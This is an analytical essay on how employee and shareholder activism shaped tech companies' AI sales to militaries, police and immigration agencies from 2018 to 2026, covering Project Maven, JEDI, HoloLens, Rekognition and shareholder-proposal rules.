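# How well shareholder and employee activism has constrained AI deployment decisions, 2018 to 2026

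## How staff and shareholders can press a company

In employee and shareholder activism over artificial intelligence (AI), people who work for technology companies or own shares in them try to influence what AI those companies build and whom they sell it to. These campaigns became common in the United States in 2018. Most have opposed sales to armed forces, police forces and immigration agencies, and in 2026 some employees also began asking for slower development of the most capable models. The companies targeted include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as frontier labs (companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

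Employees and investors rarely have the authority to cancel a contract. US company law gives the board the power to manage the business, and the board leaves daily decisions to executives. Employees and investors can try to persuade those executives or make a decision more damaging to the company. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) uses a definition of bargaining power from labour economics that suits both groups. It is the ability to harm the other side if it fails to agree, while avoiding or absorbing harm to oneself.

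### What employees can do

The usual first step is a petition or open letter. Signing takes a minute, so a manager can infer little from one signature about who would go further, but a long list of names attracts press coverage and shows undecided colleagues that they would not be alone. This publicity does the most damage to companies whose customers are the public. Belfield contrasts Google, whose business relies on people choosing its services, with Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies on large clients.

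Refusing work is harder on both staff and the company. If engineers decline a project, the company has to find others with the same skills, and the project slows in the meantime. Outsiders can withhold labour too. Belfield recounts that in April 2018, 50 signatories pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not do such work. *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022) describes the #NoTechForICE campaign, which combined protests inside companies that held contracts with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and pledges by students to withhold their labour.

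A leak forces executives to defend a project in public at a time they did not choose. If they respond by restricting internal information, they make ordinary work harder for everyone. Non-disclosure agreements make leaking riskier, and Belfield notes that they limit what people can say even after they leave the company.

Resigning is the most obvious way for employees to put pressure on a company, because the company has to replace them. Belfield cites a 2018 New York Times report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year, a sign of how scarce they were. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had quit a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers generally. But an employee can resign only once, and doing so leaves the company with one fewer internal critic.

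A union can turn scattered protests into pressure that lasts for years, backed by organisers, money and ultimately the possibility of a strike. Tech unions are young. *Weaving Privacy and Power* dates the Communications Workers of America's campaign among digital employees to January 2020 and a separate union local for tech workers to January 2021. US labour law forbids employers to fire workers for acting together over working conditions (protected concerted activity), but whether a protest about a customer qualifies is often disputed.

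Employees' leverage depends on how hard they are to replace. Belfield thought in 2020 that AI workers had strong bargaining power, but that it could weaken if the supply of trained people caught up with demand or if a larger workforce agreed less about what it wanted. Belfield also noted that a company moving from research to routine implementation would need workers with less skill, which would shift power towards management.

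### What investors can do

Investors such as pension funds often start by privately asking a company for a policy or a disclosure. The company has a reason to listen because an investor can put the request to a vote at the annual meeting, as a shareholder proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), sponsors withdrew a record 49% of environmental and social proposals before a vote in 2021, and a withdrawal often signals a settlement. Many settlements stay private and nobody keeps a central register of them, so the public record probably misses some of what investors win.

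Shareholders can also vote against directors. Under plurality voting, this is almost symbolic, because an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. But by 2017, nearly 90% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had moved to majority voting. Since 2000, the proxy adviser ISS, which advises big investors on how to vote, has generally recommended withholding votes from directors who ignore a shareholder proposal that won a majority.

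An investor who sells shares puts less pressure on a company than an employee who resigns. Another investor buys the shares, the company loses no cash, and the seller gives up the vote. Selling hurts the company only if enough holders do it to push down the share price, which makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of employees' stock pay. Some investors also have little freedom to sell. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds and other large holders, argues in *Shareholder proposals rule 14a-8* that highly diversified, long-term investors "cannot simply sell" whenever they have a concern.

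### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Shareholders usually vote before the annual meeting instead of attending it. They use proxy materials that the company sends out, so a proposal missing from those materials has little chance of passing. Under Rule 14a-8, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in these materials. The SEC adopted an earlier form of the rule in 1942. The rule covers companies that trade on an exchange or pass certain size thresholds, which leaves out many private companies.

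The SEC's *Shareholder proposals* sets modest conditions for filing a proposal. A sponsor must have held at least $2,000 of voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one, and small holders may not pool their stakes to qualify. Employees who meet these thresholds can also file. Each sponsor may submit one proposal of up to 500 words per meeting, must deliver it at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, and must present it at the meeting or send a representative. A proposal on the same subject can generally be resubmitted only if it won at least 5% of the vote after one attempt, 15% after two or 25% after three or more.

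The company can then try to exclude the proposal on any of 13 grounds. The most important for AI contracts is "ordinary business", which lets management exclude proposals about day-to-day matters because shareholders cannot practicably run a company from an annual meeting. Deciding which product to sell to which customer seems to be such a matter, but there is an exception for significant questions of social policy. Both arguments came up when a shareholder proposal asked Dow Chemical to stop making napalm, a weapon then in use in the Vietnam War. SEC staff let Dow exclude the proposal. In 1970 an appeals court doubted Dow's grounds and told the SEC to explain its decision, but the Supreme Court later vacated that ruling because the dispute had become moot. Companies have won since, as in 2015, when another appeals court let Wal-Mart exclude a proposal aimed at its gun sales, reasoning that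 choosing products is the essence of a retailer's business.

A proposal's wording therefore matters. Under guidance that SEC staff reinstated in February 2025, a proposal that dictates a specific method or outcome counts as micromanagement, while a request to evaluate an issue is generally acceptable. An investor who wants a company to stop selling face recognition to the police has good reason to ask instead for a report on the risks of selling it.

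SEC staff used to respond by letter when a company wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal from its proxy papers. They stopped answering most requests in November 2025, and the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026) ended the practice altogether. Companies must still file their reasons at least 80 days before they file their final proxy papers, but the law firm Fenwick's *SEC to Discontinue Responding to Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests* (2026) points out that a sponsor who disagrees now has to sue. In the first season under the partial withdrawal, 66% of known proposals had made it into the proxy papers by 15 June, compared with 59% a year earlier, according to a Reuters count cited in IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026). Sponsors filed six federal lawsuits. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*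 (2026) proposes to abolish the rule that governs these proposals. McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026) records that opponents were still lobbying Congress against the plan in December.

Nearly all shareholder proposals (about 98%, by some estimates) are requests, because state law gives management of the business to the board. The board may lawfully ignore them even if they win a majority. Shareholders can pass binding bylaws, but Delaware's Supreme Court has held that these may regulate how a board makes decisions and may not dictate the decisions themselves. A bylaw against selling AI to armies would very likely fail on that ground. Boards do carry out some proposals that win a majority. The Congressional Research Service cites research on such proposals from 1997 to 2004, which found that the share companies carried out nearly doubled after 2002, to more than 40%, but remained below half.

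At some technology companies, outside shareholders have almost no chance of winning a majority vote because founders hold shares with more votes than those sold to the public. Under this dual-class structure, a founder who owns a tenth of the shares, with ten votes each, can outvote all other shareholders combined if their shares carry one vote each.

### The manager's choice

Suppose an executive cares only about the company's profit, and staff or investors object to a contract. The executive should keep it if

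V + F > R + H + C

where V is the profit on the contract and F the expected profit on later business it opens. On the other side, R is the expected cost of resignations, H the cost of harder hiring and C the expected loss of other customers. "Expected" means the size of a gain or loss multiplied by its probability. Only costs that dropping the contract would avoid belong on the right: engineers who would leave anyway do not count.

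Here are two cases. Every figure is invented, in millions of dollars, and each resignation costs 1 million.

| | Small contract | Very large contract |
|---|---|---|
| Profit (V) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Later business (F) | 10% chance of 200 = 20 | 30% chance of 5,000 = 1,500 |
| **Gain from keeping it** | **30** | **2,500** |
| Resignations (R) | 40 people = 40 | 200 people = 200 |
| Harder hiring (H) | 10 | 50 |
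| Lost customers (C) | 5% chance of 100 = 5 | 5% chance of 500 = 25 |
| **Cost of keeping it** | **55** | **275** |

The executive drops the small contract and keeps the large one, even though the protest against the large one is five times as costly. Resignations alone would reverse the decision to keep the large contract only if more than 2,425 people left. The decision to drop the small contract depends on the low chance of later business. If that chance rose from 10% to 25%, the gain would be 60, which exceeds 55, and the executive would keep the contract. A pilot project worth very little can be worth defending if the executive expects it to lead to later business, and outsiders will seldom know what the executive expects.

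The weakest assumption is that every resignation costs the company the same amount. If the 40 people who leave are the only ones who can train the company's next model, the cost could be many times higher. A small group at a frontier lab might therefore have more power than thousands of staff at a large, diversified company.

Dropping a contract can also hurt a company in ways the inequality leaves out. Staff who support the work may resent the decision, and a government may hesitate to rely on a supplier that withdraws when its engineers object. Apart from money, managers who reject a staff veto can argue that elected governments answer to voters and courts for what their armies and police do, while a few thousand engineers or a fund with $25,000 of stock answer to nobody. Campaigners reply that companies choose their customers all the time, that law tends to lag behind new technology, and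 that workers are entitled to a say in whether they build a weapon.

### When a rival is willing

If a competitor would take the contract, the company that refuses it still gives up V and F in full, but the customer loses only the difference between its first and second choices, plus the time it takes to switch. For example, if the competitor's system is nearly as good and takes six months to install, the refusal delays an army by about six months.

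Belfield describes military AI as a game with three players (staff, management and government), each able to block a change by refusing. Staff can block the government only if staff at every capable supplier refuse together. If one capable supplier is willing, staff at the other companies can block only their own employers. Managers conclude that refusing gives the revenue, and any influence over how the customer uses the tool, to a less careful firm. This argument is good when a comparable rival is ready to take over, but much weaker when switching takes years. It also does not answer employees who object to taking part themselves.

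### Judging what a campaign achieved

One of three tests that apply to every case is whether the pressure caused the change. Timing alone is poor evidence of this. In 1970, activists put two proposals on social responsibility to General Motors' shareholders, and each won less than 3% of the vote. Within months, the company named its first African-American director and set up board committees on its environmental and social efforts. The campaign may have caused these changes, or the wider politics of 1970 might have led to them anyway. Better evidence would be an internal document, an executive's account, or a comparison with a similar company that faced no campaign.

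The next test is whether the change lasted, since a company can rewrite a policy or sign a new contract once attention fades. The last test is for displacement, where one company withdraws and a rival supplies the same customer.

Outcomes also differ in size. From least to most restrictive, they run as follows:

1. The company publishes a report or an explanation.
2. It adopts a general policy or a review procedure, such as human rights due diligence, a process for finding and preventing harm to people's rights through its products and customers.
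3. It writes limits on use into a contract. The opposite is an "any lawful use" term, which lets a government use the model for every purpose the law allows.
4. It ends, declines or does not renew a contract, or cuts off part of a service to one customer.
5. It stops selling the technology to a whole class of customers.
6. No company supplies that use of AI.

The steps are ranked by how much a customer loses, so someone who thinks the police or the army should have these tools will see the later steps as more harmful. Most shareholder proposals ask for the first or second step, so a company can grant everything an investor asks for and still keep every contract. One company can take steps four and five on its own, but the sixth requires every capable supplier to hold back, whether by agreement, by law or because their staffs all refuse.

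## 2018: Google staff oppose Project Maven

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were collecting more video than its analysts could watch. The project's first task was to build software that could spot vehicles and other objects in the footage. Google's part became public in March 2018, when *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, described the work in Gizmodo, a technology site. The Pentagon wanted to detect up to 38 categories of object and to track individuals as they came and went. It had reportedly been using the software against Islamic State since December 2017.

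### A small contract with large prospects

Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven in September 2017. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, later told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Internal emails from the month of the signing contained higher figures, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). In one of them, Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google.

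Black also wrote that Google should expect spending of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept read this as Google's future revenue, though it could equally mean the Pentagon's total budget for Maven. Black tied the deal to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to the cloud, apparently a reference to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which Black called "priceless".

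Google had competitors for the work from the start. Black described a five-month race that included Amazon, and noted that Amazon's cloud already handled some Maven workloads.

The company kept its role quiet. It worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, and neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the story would be "red meat to the media". Black expected the news to get out eventually and suggested that Google release it on its own terms, but Google never did.

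### The letter and the resignations

Word of the project spread on an internal mailing list in late February 2018, and the press reported it within about a week. Google replied that it was supplying TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. It called the work "non-offensive" and said the software only flagged images for a person to review.

Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked Google to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures in early April. A company spokesman responded that most people had signed before Google had a chance to explain the project, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. But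 the number of signatures kept growing after Google explained the project, to nearly 4,000 in May and more than 4,000 by June.

About a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should be responsible for potentially lethal work, or that Google should do no military work at all. Others complained that executives had become less open and had stopped listening. Some also had grievances beyond Maven, including Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its handling of diversity. One said they saw no reason to stay because they could no longer recommend the company to anyone.

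The staff had outside support. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* records that more than 90 academics signed an open letter calling on Google to end the work. The Tech Workers Coalition, which wants employees to have a say in company decisions, started a petition in April that also asked IBM and Amazon to refuse Pentagon work, in an attempt to keep the work from moving from Google to its competitors.

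### The case for the work

In the summer of 2017, before the protest began, Colonel Drew Cukor, Maven's chief, told a conference that the United States was in an AI arms race and could build the systems it needed only with commercial partners. That October, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, the project's director, told Google's Maven team that the Department of Defense should never again field anything without built-in AI. After Google's role became public, a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss any contractors.

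Greene defended Maven at a Google staff meeting soon after the news broke. She and other employees later hosted several debates, with speakers for and against. The company said the software was intended to save lives and spare people very tedious work. This is a serious argument, because an analyst who has watched drone video for hours will miss things, and a civilian whom the analyst misses may die in a strike. Opponents could answer that software that finds people faster also helps an army attack them faster, and that Google would not choose between those uses.

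Google pointed out that TensorFlow was open-source software. If anyone could download it, Google's contribution was less special than its critics feared, but its departure also did less to constrain the Pentagon, which could keep using the software.

### Google lets the contract lapse

The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May 2018. The next day Greene told cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven" (ITPro Today, *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash*, 2018). Three people told Gizmodo that Greene explained the decision by saying the backlash had been terrible for the company and Google would not choose to pursue Maven now. She added that Google had taken on the work when it was chasing military business more aggressively (Gizmodo's account, reproduced in Boing Boing, *Citing bad publicity and internal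 dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract*, 2018).

This is good evidence that the pressure caused the decision, although it is second-hand. "Backlash" covers bad press as well as staff anger, but the two are hard to separate because the coverage was largely about the staff's anger and relied on what employees told reporters.

The protest succeeded even though the later business (F in the inequality set out earlier) was potentially large, so the small size of the contract is not enough to explain why it succeeded. Google served out the contract instead of cancelling it as the letter had asked, so it gave up the chance of a follow-on but none of the original $15 million.

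Suppose a follow-on contract would have brought Google $250 million a year for five years at a 20% profit margin, and Google had a one-in-five chance of winning it. The expected profit is $50 million. If renewing had driven out another 1% of the 4,000 signatories, at the earlier figure of $1 million per resignation, it would have cost Google $40 million. Google would then be better off leaving if harder hiring and lost customers cost it more than another $10 million. Only the $250 million and the 4,000 signatures are real figures, but the example shows how a modest risk of further departures could outweigh a promising contract.

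Several things made that risk believable. AI engineers were scarce, and Google's mailing lists and staff meetings let thousands of employees discover that they agreed. The secrecy hurt executives once the emails came out, because staff could compare the $9 million they had heard about with the larger sums in the emails. Google also depended on users' trust, which Li had worried about from the beginning.

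When Greene announced that Google would drop Maven, her division was still pursuing JEDI, a larger Pentagon contract, so executives could hope to calm the staff and still win it.

### The AI Principles

In June 2018 Google published seven principles for its AI work, along with a list of applications it would not pursue. It promised not to design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
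- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to help directly in injuring them;
- surveillance tools that break "internationally accepted norms";
- anything meant for a purpose that conflicts with international law or human rights, as generally understood.

In the same document, Google said it would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

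The protest probably deserves much of the credit for these limits. Google had said in March, when it first answered questions about Maven, that it was working on "policies and safeguards", and several of those who resigned in May complained that it had still not produced them. But the pledge was narrower than the staff's demand that Google never build warfare technology. It ruled out only technology whose main purpose was to injure people, which might not have excluded Maven itself. Maven's software labelled video for human analysts, and Google could have argued that its main purpose was analysis.

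Google kept its promise not to renew the Maven contract, but in 2025 it removed its pledge on weapons, about seven years after making it. By then staff also had fewer places to organise, because Google had closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists after Maven, a source told Fortune (2026).

### JEDI

Google withdrew from the JEDI competition in October 2018, days before bids were due. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract went beyond its government certifications. In an interview with Federal News Network (2018), Black added that the Pentagon wanted a single supplier, while Google would have liked to bid for some of the work. She also said the decision had nothing to do with Maven.

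The Tech Workers Coalition disagreed. In a statement quoted by CircleID (2018), it said that Google had spent considerable resources courting military officials and had dropped out only because of sustained pressure from employees. Google was still interested in the Pentagon that autumn. Pichai secretly visited in late September to try to repair relations, according to Data Center Dynamics.

The certifications are the main reason to doubt the coalition's account. JEDI required Level 6 security certification, which apparently only Amazon, the favourite, had reached. Microsoft had Level 5, and Gadgets 360 reported that Google had only a provisional certification to handle data of "moderate" sensitivity. A company that expects to lose has a motive to withdraw early and cite its principles.

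But Microsoft also lacked Level 6 in October 2018 and still won the contract in 2019. The protest may also have contributed to Google's weak position. In 2017 Black had valued the Maven deal partly because the Pentagon was speeding up Google's certification. Google may have lost that help when it left Maven, though nobody involved has said so.

Staff pressure was therefore probably one of several causes. It led to the principles that Google cited, and it made another fight over a military contract look damaging. However, the executive in charge blamed the backlash for the Maven decision, while the executive who explained the JEDI decision denied that it was connected to staff pressure.

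Google's absence made little difference to the Pentagon, which still had Amazon and Microsoft bidding for the $10 billion cloud contract. *Pentagon discards $10 billion cloud deal awarded to Microsoft* (Nix and Capaccio, 2021) reported that the Pentagon scrapped the contract in 2021 after years of disputes and planned to divide the work between those two companies.

### Who took over Maven

Maven also continued without Google. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work. The new contractor would run some of its workloads on Google's ordinary cloud servers but would not use Google's AI services, an arrangement that had passed Google's own ethics review. Google had also worked with the Pentagon on the transition, so the change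 of contractor probably caused the military little delay.

Palantir, which built its Maven Smart System for the project, gained the most in the end. A similar protest would have less force against Palantir, because it has few consumers to offend. Around 2022 the Pentagon began dividing responsibility for Maven between its mapping and satellite-imagery agency and its AI office. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The new ceiling is more than 80 times what Google was due to receive.

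The software now does far more than label video. Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026) describes how it combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and identifies possible targets. Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that people still choose and approve targets. The employees who signed the 2018 letter were right to expect that Maven would move closer to the use of force. Managers who argue that one company's refusal achieves little can also point to this history, since the Pentagon got its system anyway and Google had no say in what it became. A supporter of the military would add that it was fortunate another supplier was willing to do the work.

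In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget. The system had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In November Poland bought it for its armed forces in a deal valued at $300 million (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*).

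## 2018 to 2020: campaigns against sales to police and immigration agencies

In June 2018, weeks after Google told staff it would leave Project Maven, employees at Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon asked their executives to drop government customers. The Trump administration was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border at the time, and much of the employees' anger was at the agencies carrying out the policy. None of the campaigns against immigration agencies or the army ended a contract.

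### Contracts with immigration agencies

Microsoft's dispute began when an old company blog post about its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) resurfaced. In the post, Microsoft advertised that its cloud could help the agency speed up face recognition. More than 100 employees signed an open letter asking chief executive Satya Nadella to cancel the contract, worth $19.4 million according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract*, and to refuse clients that violate international human rights law.

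Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella called the family separations "abhorrent" but kept the company's ICE contract. He said it covered only older mail, calendar, messaging and document systems (Bach (2018), *CEO Satya Nadella Says He’s Against Family Separation*). Jezebel's *Microsoft Workers Reportedly Confront CEO With Petition Demanding Termination of ICE Contract* reported that a petition against the contract had 500 staff signatures by late July, and that employees questioned Nadella about it at an event for interns. In October 2019, Microsoft staff circulated another letter, against an ICE contract at GitHub, the company's code-hosting subsidiary (Bergen and Bass (2019), *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub’s ICE Contract*), but GitHub also kept its contract.

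Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, began supplying US Customs and Border Protection in March 2018. More than 650 employees asked Marc Benioff, the chief executive, to reconsider the contract. Benioff called the separation of migrant families immoral but said the agency used Salesforce's tools for recruiting and communications, not at the border, according to Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018). The company pledged $1 million to help the affected families. RAICES, a Texas charity that worked to reunite them, turned down a $250,000 donation from Salesforce (Bach, 2018, *Why a Nonprofit That Helps Separated Migrant Families Turned Down a $250,000*).

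Salesforce employees won a review procedure, the second step on the scale set out earlier, but the company did not cut its sales to the border agency. A company spokesperson told Maldonado (2019), in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out*, that conversations with employees had led Salesforce to create an Office of Ethical and Humane Use of Technology and hire someone to run it.

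Google employees launched a petition in August 2019 asking the company not to bid for a border agency's cloud contract or work for ICE. It had 70 signatures at the start, according to Fortune (2019). In November, 1,137 employees signed a letter that made a similar demand, along with several on climate change. Google had still not answered the August petition by June 2020.

Nadella and Benioff both defended their companies' contracts by separating office software from the policy it indirectly supported. That defence does not answer employees who object to the agency itself, since an agency that detains people needs email to do it. But the companies had a good reason to draw the distinction. If supplying office software counted as taking part in the policy, a company would have to review every public body it serves, and employees who disagree about immigration would have to settle that disagreement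 at work.

### HoloLens and Microsoft's case for serving the military

In November 2018, Microsoft won a $479 million army contract to build prototype headsets based on HoloLens, which overlays graphics on what the wearer sees. The army wanted to add night vision, targeting and threat recognition, and might eventually buy more than 100,000 headsets.

The following February, Microsoft employees wrote that they "did not sign up to develop weapons". They demanded that the company cancel the contract, stop all weapons development under a public policy, and appoint an outside ethics board with power to enforce that policy. BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* reported just over 50 signatures at publication. The count passed 100 within days, and the largest reported figure is 290.

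Microsoft had prepared its answer the previous autumn, while bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract that Google had just abandoned. Some employees had published an open letter against that bid as well. In Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018), the company's president, Brad Smith, argued as follows:

- People who risk their lives to defend the country deserve its best technology. The US military has fought just wars as well as making mistakes, and it also helps after disasters.
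- Autonomous weapons raise serious ethical questions, but armies have faced such questions about new weapons before, and laws and public policy have proved vital in dealing with them.
- In the United States, civilians control the military through the executive, Congress and the courts, so those are the places to settle how it uses AI.
- A company that leaves the market has less chance to influence the rules, and the debate loses people who understand the technology.
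- Employees may disagree, and Microsoft would help those who want to change projects.

After the HoloLens letter, Nadella told CNN (2019) that Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". He added that the decision was not up to 50, or even 100,000, people in one company.

The appeal to democracy is the hardest argument for campaigners to answer, but electing the people who command the army does not oblige any particular company to supply it. The argument about influence is weaker, because a supplier that announces it will stay gives up its best means of bargaining over how the customer uses the product.

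The employees also had a good objection to the offer of a transfer. Engineers had worked on HoloLens believing it would help architects, surgeons and gamers, and learned of the army's plans only after they had built it, so a transfer could not withdraw the work they had already done.

Microsoft kept the contract, and in 2021 the army agreed to a production deal worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. The programme then had technical problems, including headsets that gave soldiers headaches and nausea. In February 2025, six years after the letter, Microsoft and the defence company Anduril announced that Anduril would take over the programme, with Microsoft still supplying cloud services. The headset's poor performance explains this change much better than the protest does.

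### Amazon and Rekognition

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, revealed that Amazon was selling police its Rekognition software, which compares a face in one image with faces in others and can also guess attributes such as a person's sex. A month later the ACLU delivered more than 150,000 petition signatures to Amazon, along with a letter from nearly 70 organisations and another from shareholders (ACLU, *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition*, 2018).

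Employees joined in the same week, asking Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, to stop selling Rekognition to police and to remove Palantir, which supplied ICE, from Amazon's cloud (Gray (2018), in *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*). They also wanted Amazon to review how police used its services and publish the results, according to Privacy SOS's *Amazon workers demand the company stop selling face surveillance tech to police*. In October an anonymous employee said the request had more than 450 signatures.

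Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, defended Rekognition at a staff meeting, according to a transcript in BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Execs Addressed Concerns About Amazon Rekognition And ICE*. He said the service had helped to stop human trafficking and reunite missing children with their parents. He also said that any technology can do harm and that Amazon would cut off customers who violated people's constitutional rights. If governments wrote stricter rules, he said, Amazon would follow them.

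The benefits Jassy named are real, and a ban on police use could eliminate them along with the harms. But the safeguard depended on Amazon learning of abuse, and an employee objected that terms of service work only after the damage is done. Natasha Lamb of Arjuna Capital, which had signed the shareholders' letter, worried about the software's accuracy and the damage to Amazon's brand. Amazon kept selling the software to police for another year and a half.

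### June 2020

On 25 May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police violence spread across the country. Three companies changed their face recognition policies within four days in June.

IBM acted first. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition and opposed using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). IBM would still support existing clients (ASIS International, *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*). On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition. The next day Smith said that Microsoft had not been selling face recognition to police and would not do so until there was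 a national law (Michigan Public, 2020).

Employees who asked for more that month did not get it. More than 1,600 Google employees demanded an end to all technology sales to police, citing a contract to supply Gmail and other office software to the force in Clarkstown, near New York City. Google refused and said that its general computing products would remain available to police (Bergen, 2020, *Google workers ask CEO to end company's work with police*). It also pointed out that it had declined years earlier to sell face recognition commercially (TheWrap, *Google Employees Demand Cancellation of Police Contracts*). At Microsoft, 250 employees asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police, and executives ignored the request.

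### Why the companies acted

Staff pressure was probably a minor cause. Amazon executives rejected their employees' demand in 2018 and accepted part of it in 2020, with no new staff revolt to explain the change. IBM, which acted first, had faced no comparably prominent staff campaign over face recognition. Most of the protests since Maven had also been small. The table compares the highest reported number of signatures with the approximate workforce at the time.

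| Campaign | Signatures | Workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven (2018) | 5,000 | 85,000 | 5.9% |
| Salesforce, border agency (2018) | 650 | 30,000 | 2.2% |
| Google, police (2020) | 1,650 | 127,000 | 1.3% |
| Microsoft, ICE (2018) | 500 | 130,000 | 0.4% |
| Microsoft, HoloLens (2019) | 290 | 130,000 | 0.2% |
| Amazon, Rekognition (2018) | 450 | 500,000 | 0.1% |

The Amazon figure is misleadingly low because most of the company's employees worked in warehouses. Even so, Microsoft executives had far less reason than Google's to fear mass resignations.

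Investors acting alone had even less effect. Amazon's shareholders had already rejected proposals about Rekognition at two annual meetings. But the investors who complained helped keep the subject in the news, and Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credits them and civil rights groups for years of pressure.

Research on errors probably mattered more, because it gave critics stronger grounds than a fear of misuse. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's product was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. The following year Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that Amazon's product, Rekognition, was wrong for 31% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Amazon correctly objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a police photograph,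 so the results do not show how often Rekognition would identify the wrong suspect. But they made it hard to claim that the software worked equally well for everyone. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had turned down a California police force because errors would lead officers to stop women and minorities too often.

Yet the studies were more than a year old by June 2020, and Amazon had disputed them throughout. The protests were new, and it is hard to believe that three companies would have moved in the same week without them. Krishna's letter named George Floyd. Amazon's statement mentioned neither Floyd nor the protests, as The Nation Thailand's *Amazon bans police use of its facial-recognition technology for a year* (2020) points out. Amazon said instead that Congress seemed ready to regulate.

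Congress was considering a police reform bill that would have restricted federal use of face recognition and banned it on police body cameras. A company that expects a law has reason to stop selling until it knows the rules, and pausing voluntarily may make legislators more willing to listen to it when they write them. This explains the one-year limit well, but it explains later events less well, since the bill never became law and Amazon extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021, according to the ACLU (2021).

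Most likely, the protests determined when the companies acted, and the research and two years of campaigning determined which product they gave up. It also helped that giving it up cost them little. Microsoft said it had no police customers for face recognition. Amazon's best-known police customers were a county in Oregon and the city of Orlando, which had already abandoned its trial. In the earlier inequality, the profit (V) was tiny and the risk of offending other customers (C) had suddenly become large. Cloud and office contracts with police were worth more and attracted less public anger, so Google and Microsoft kept them.

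### Police use after the pauses

The restrictions at Amazon and Microsoft were still in force in 2024, but both have gaps. Amazon's terms bar police from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. Police can still use the software's other functions. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project using Rekognition to search images for content such as weapons and nudity.

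Microsoft extended its ban in 2024, when it prohibited US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. For police in other countries, the rule covered only real-time recognition with mobile cameras, such as body cameras. Neither company publishes a list of its police customers, so outsiders mostly cannot check whether the companies comply.

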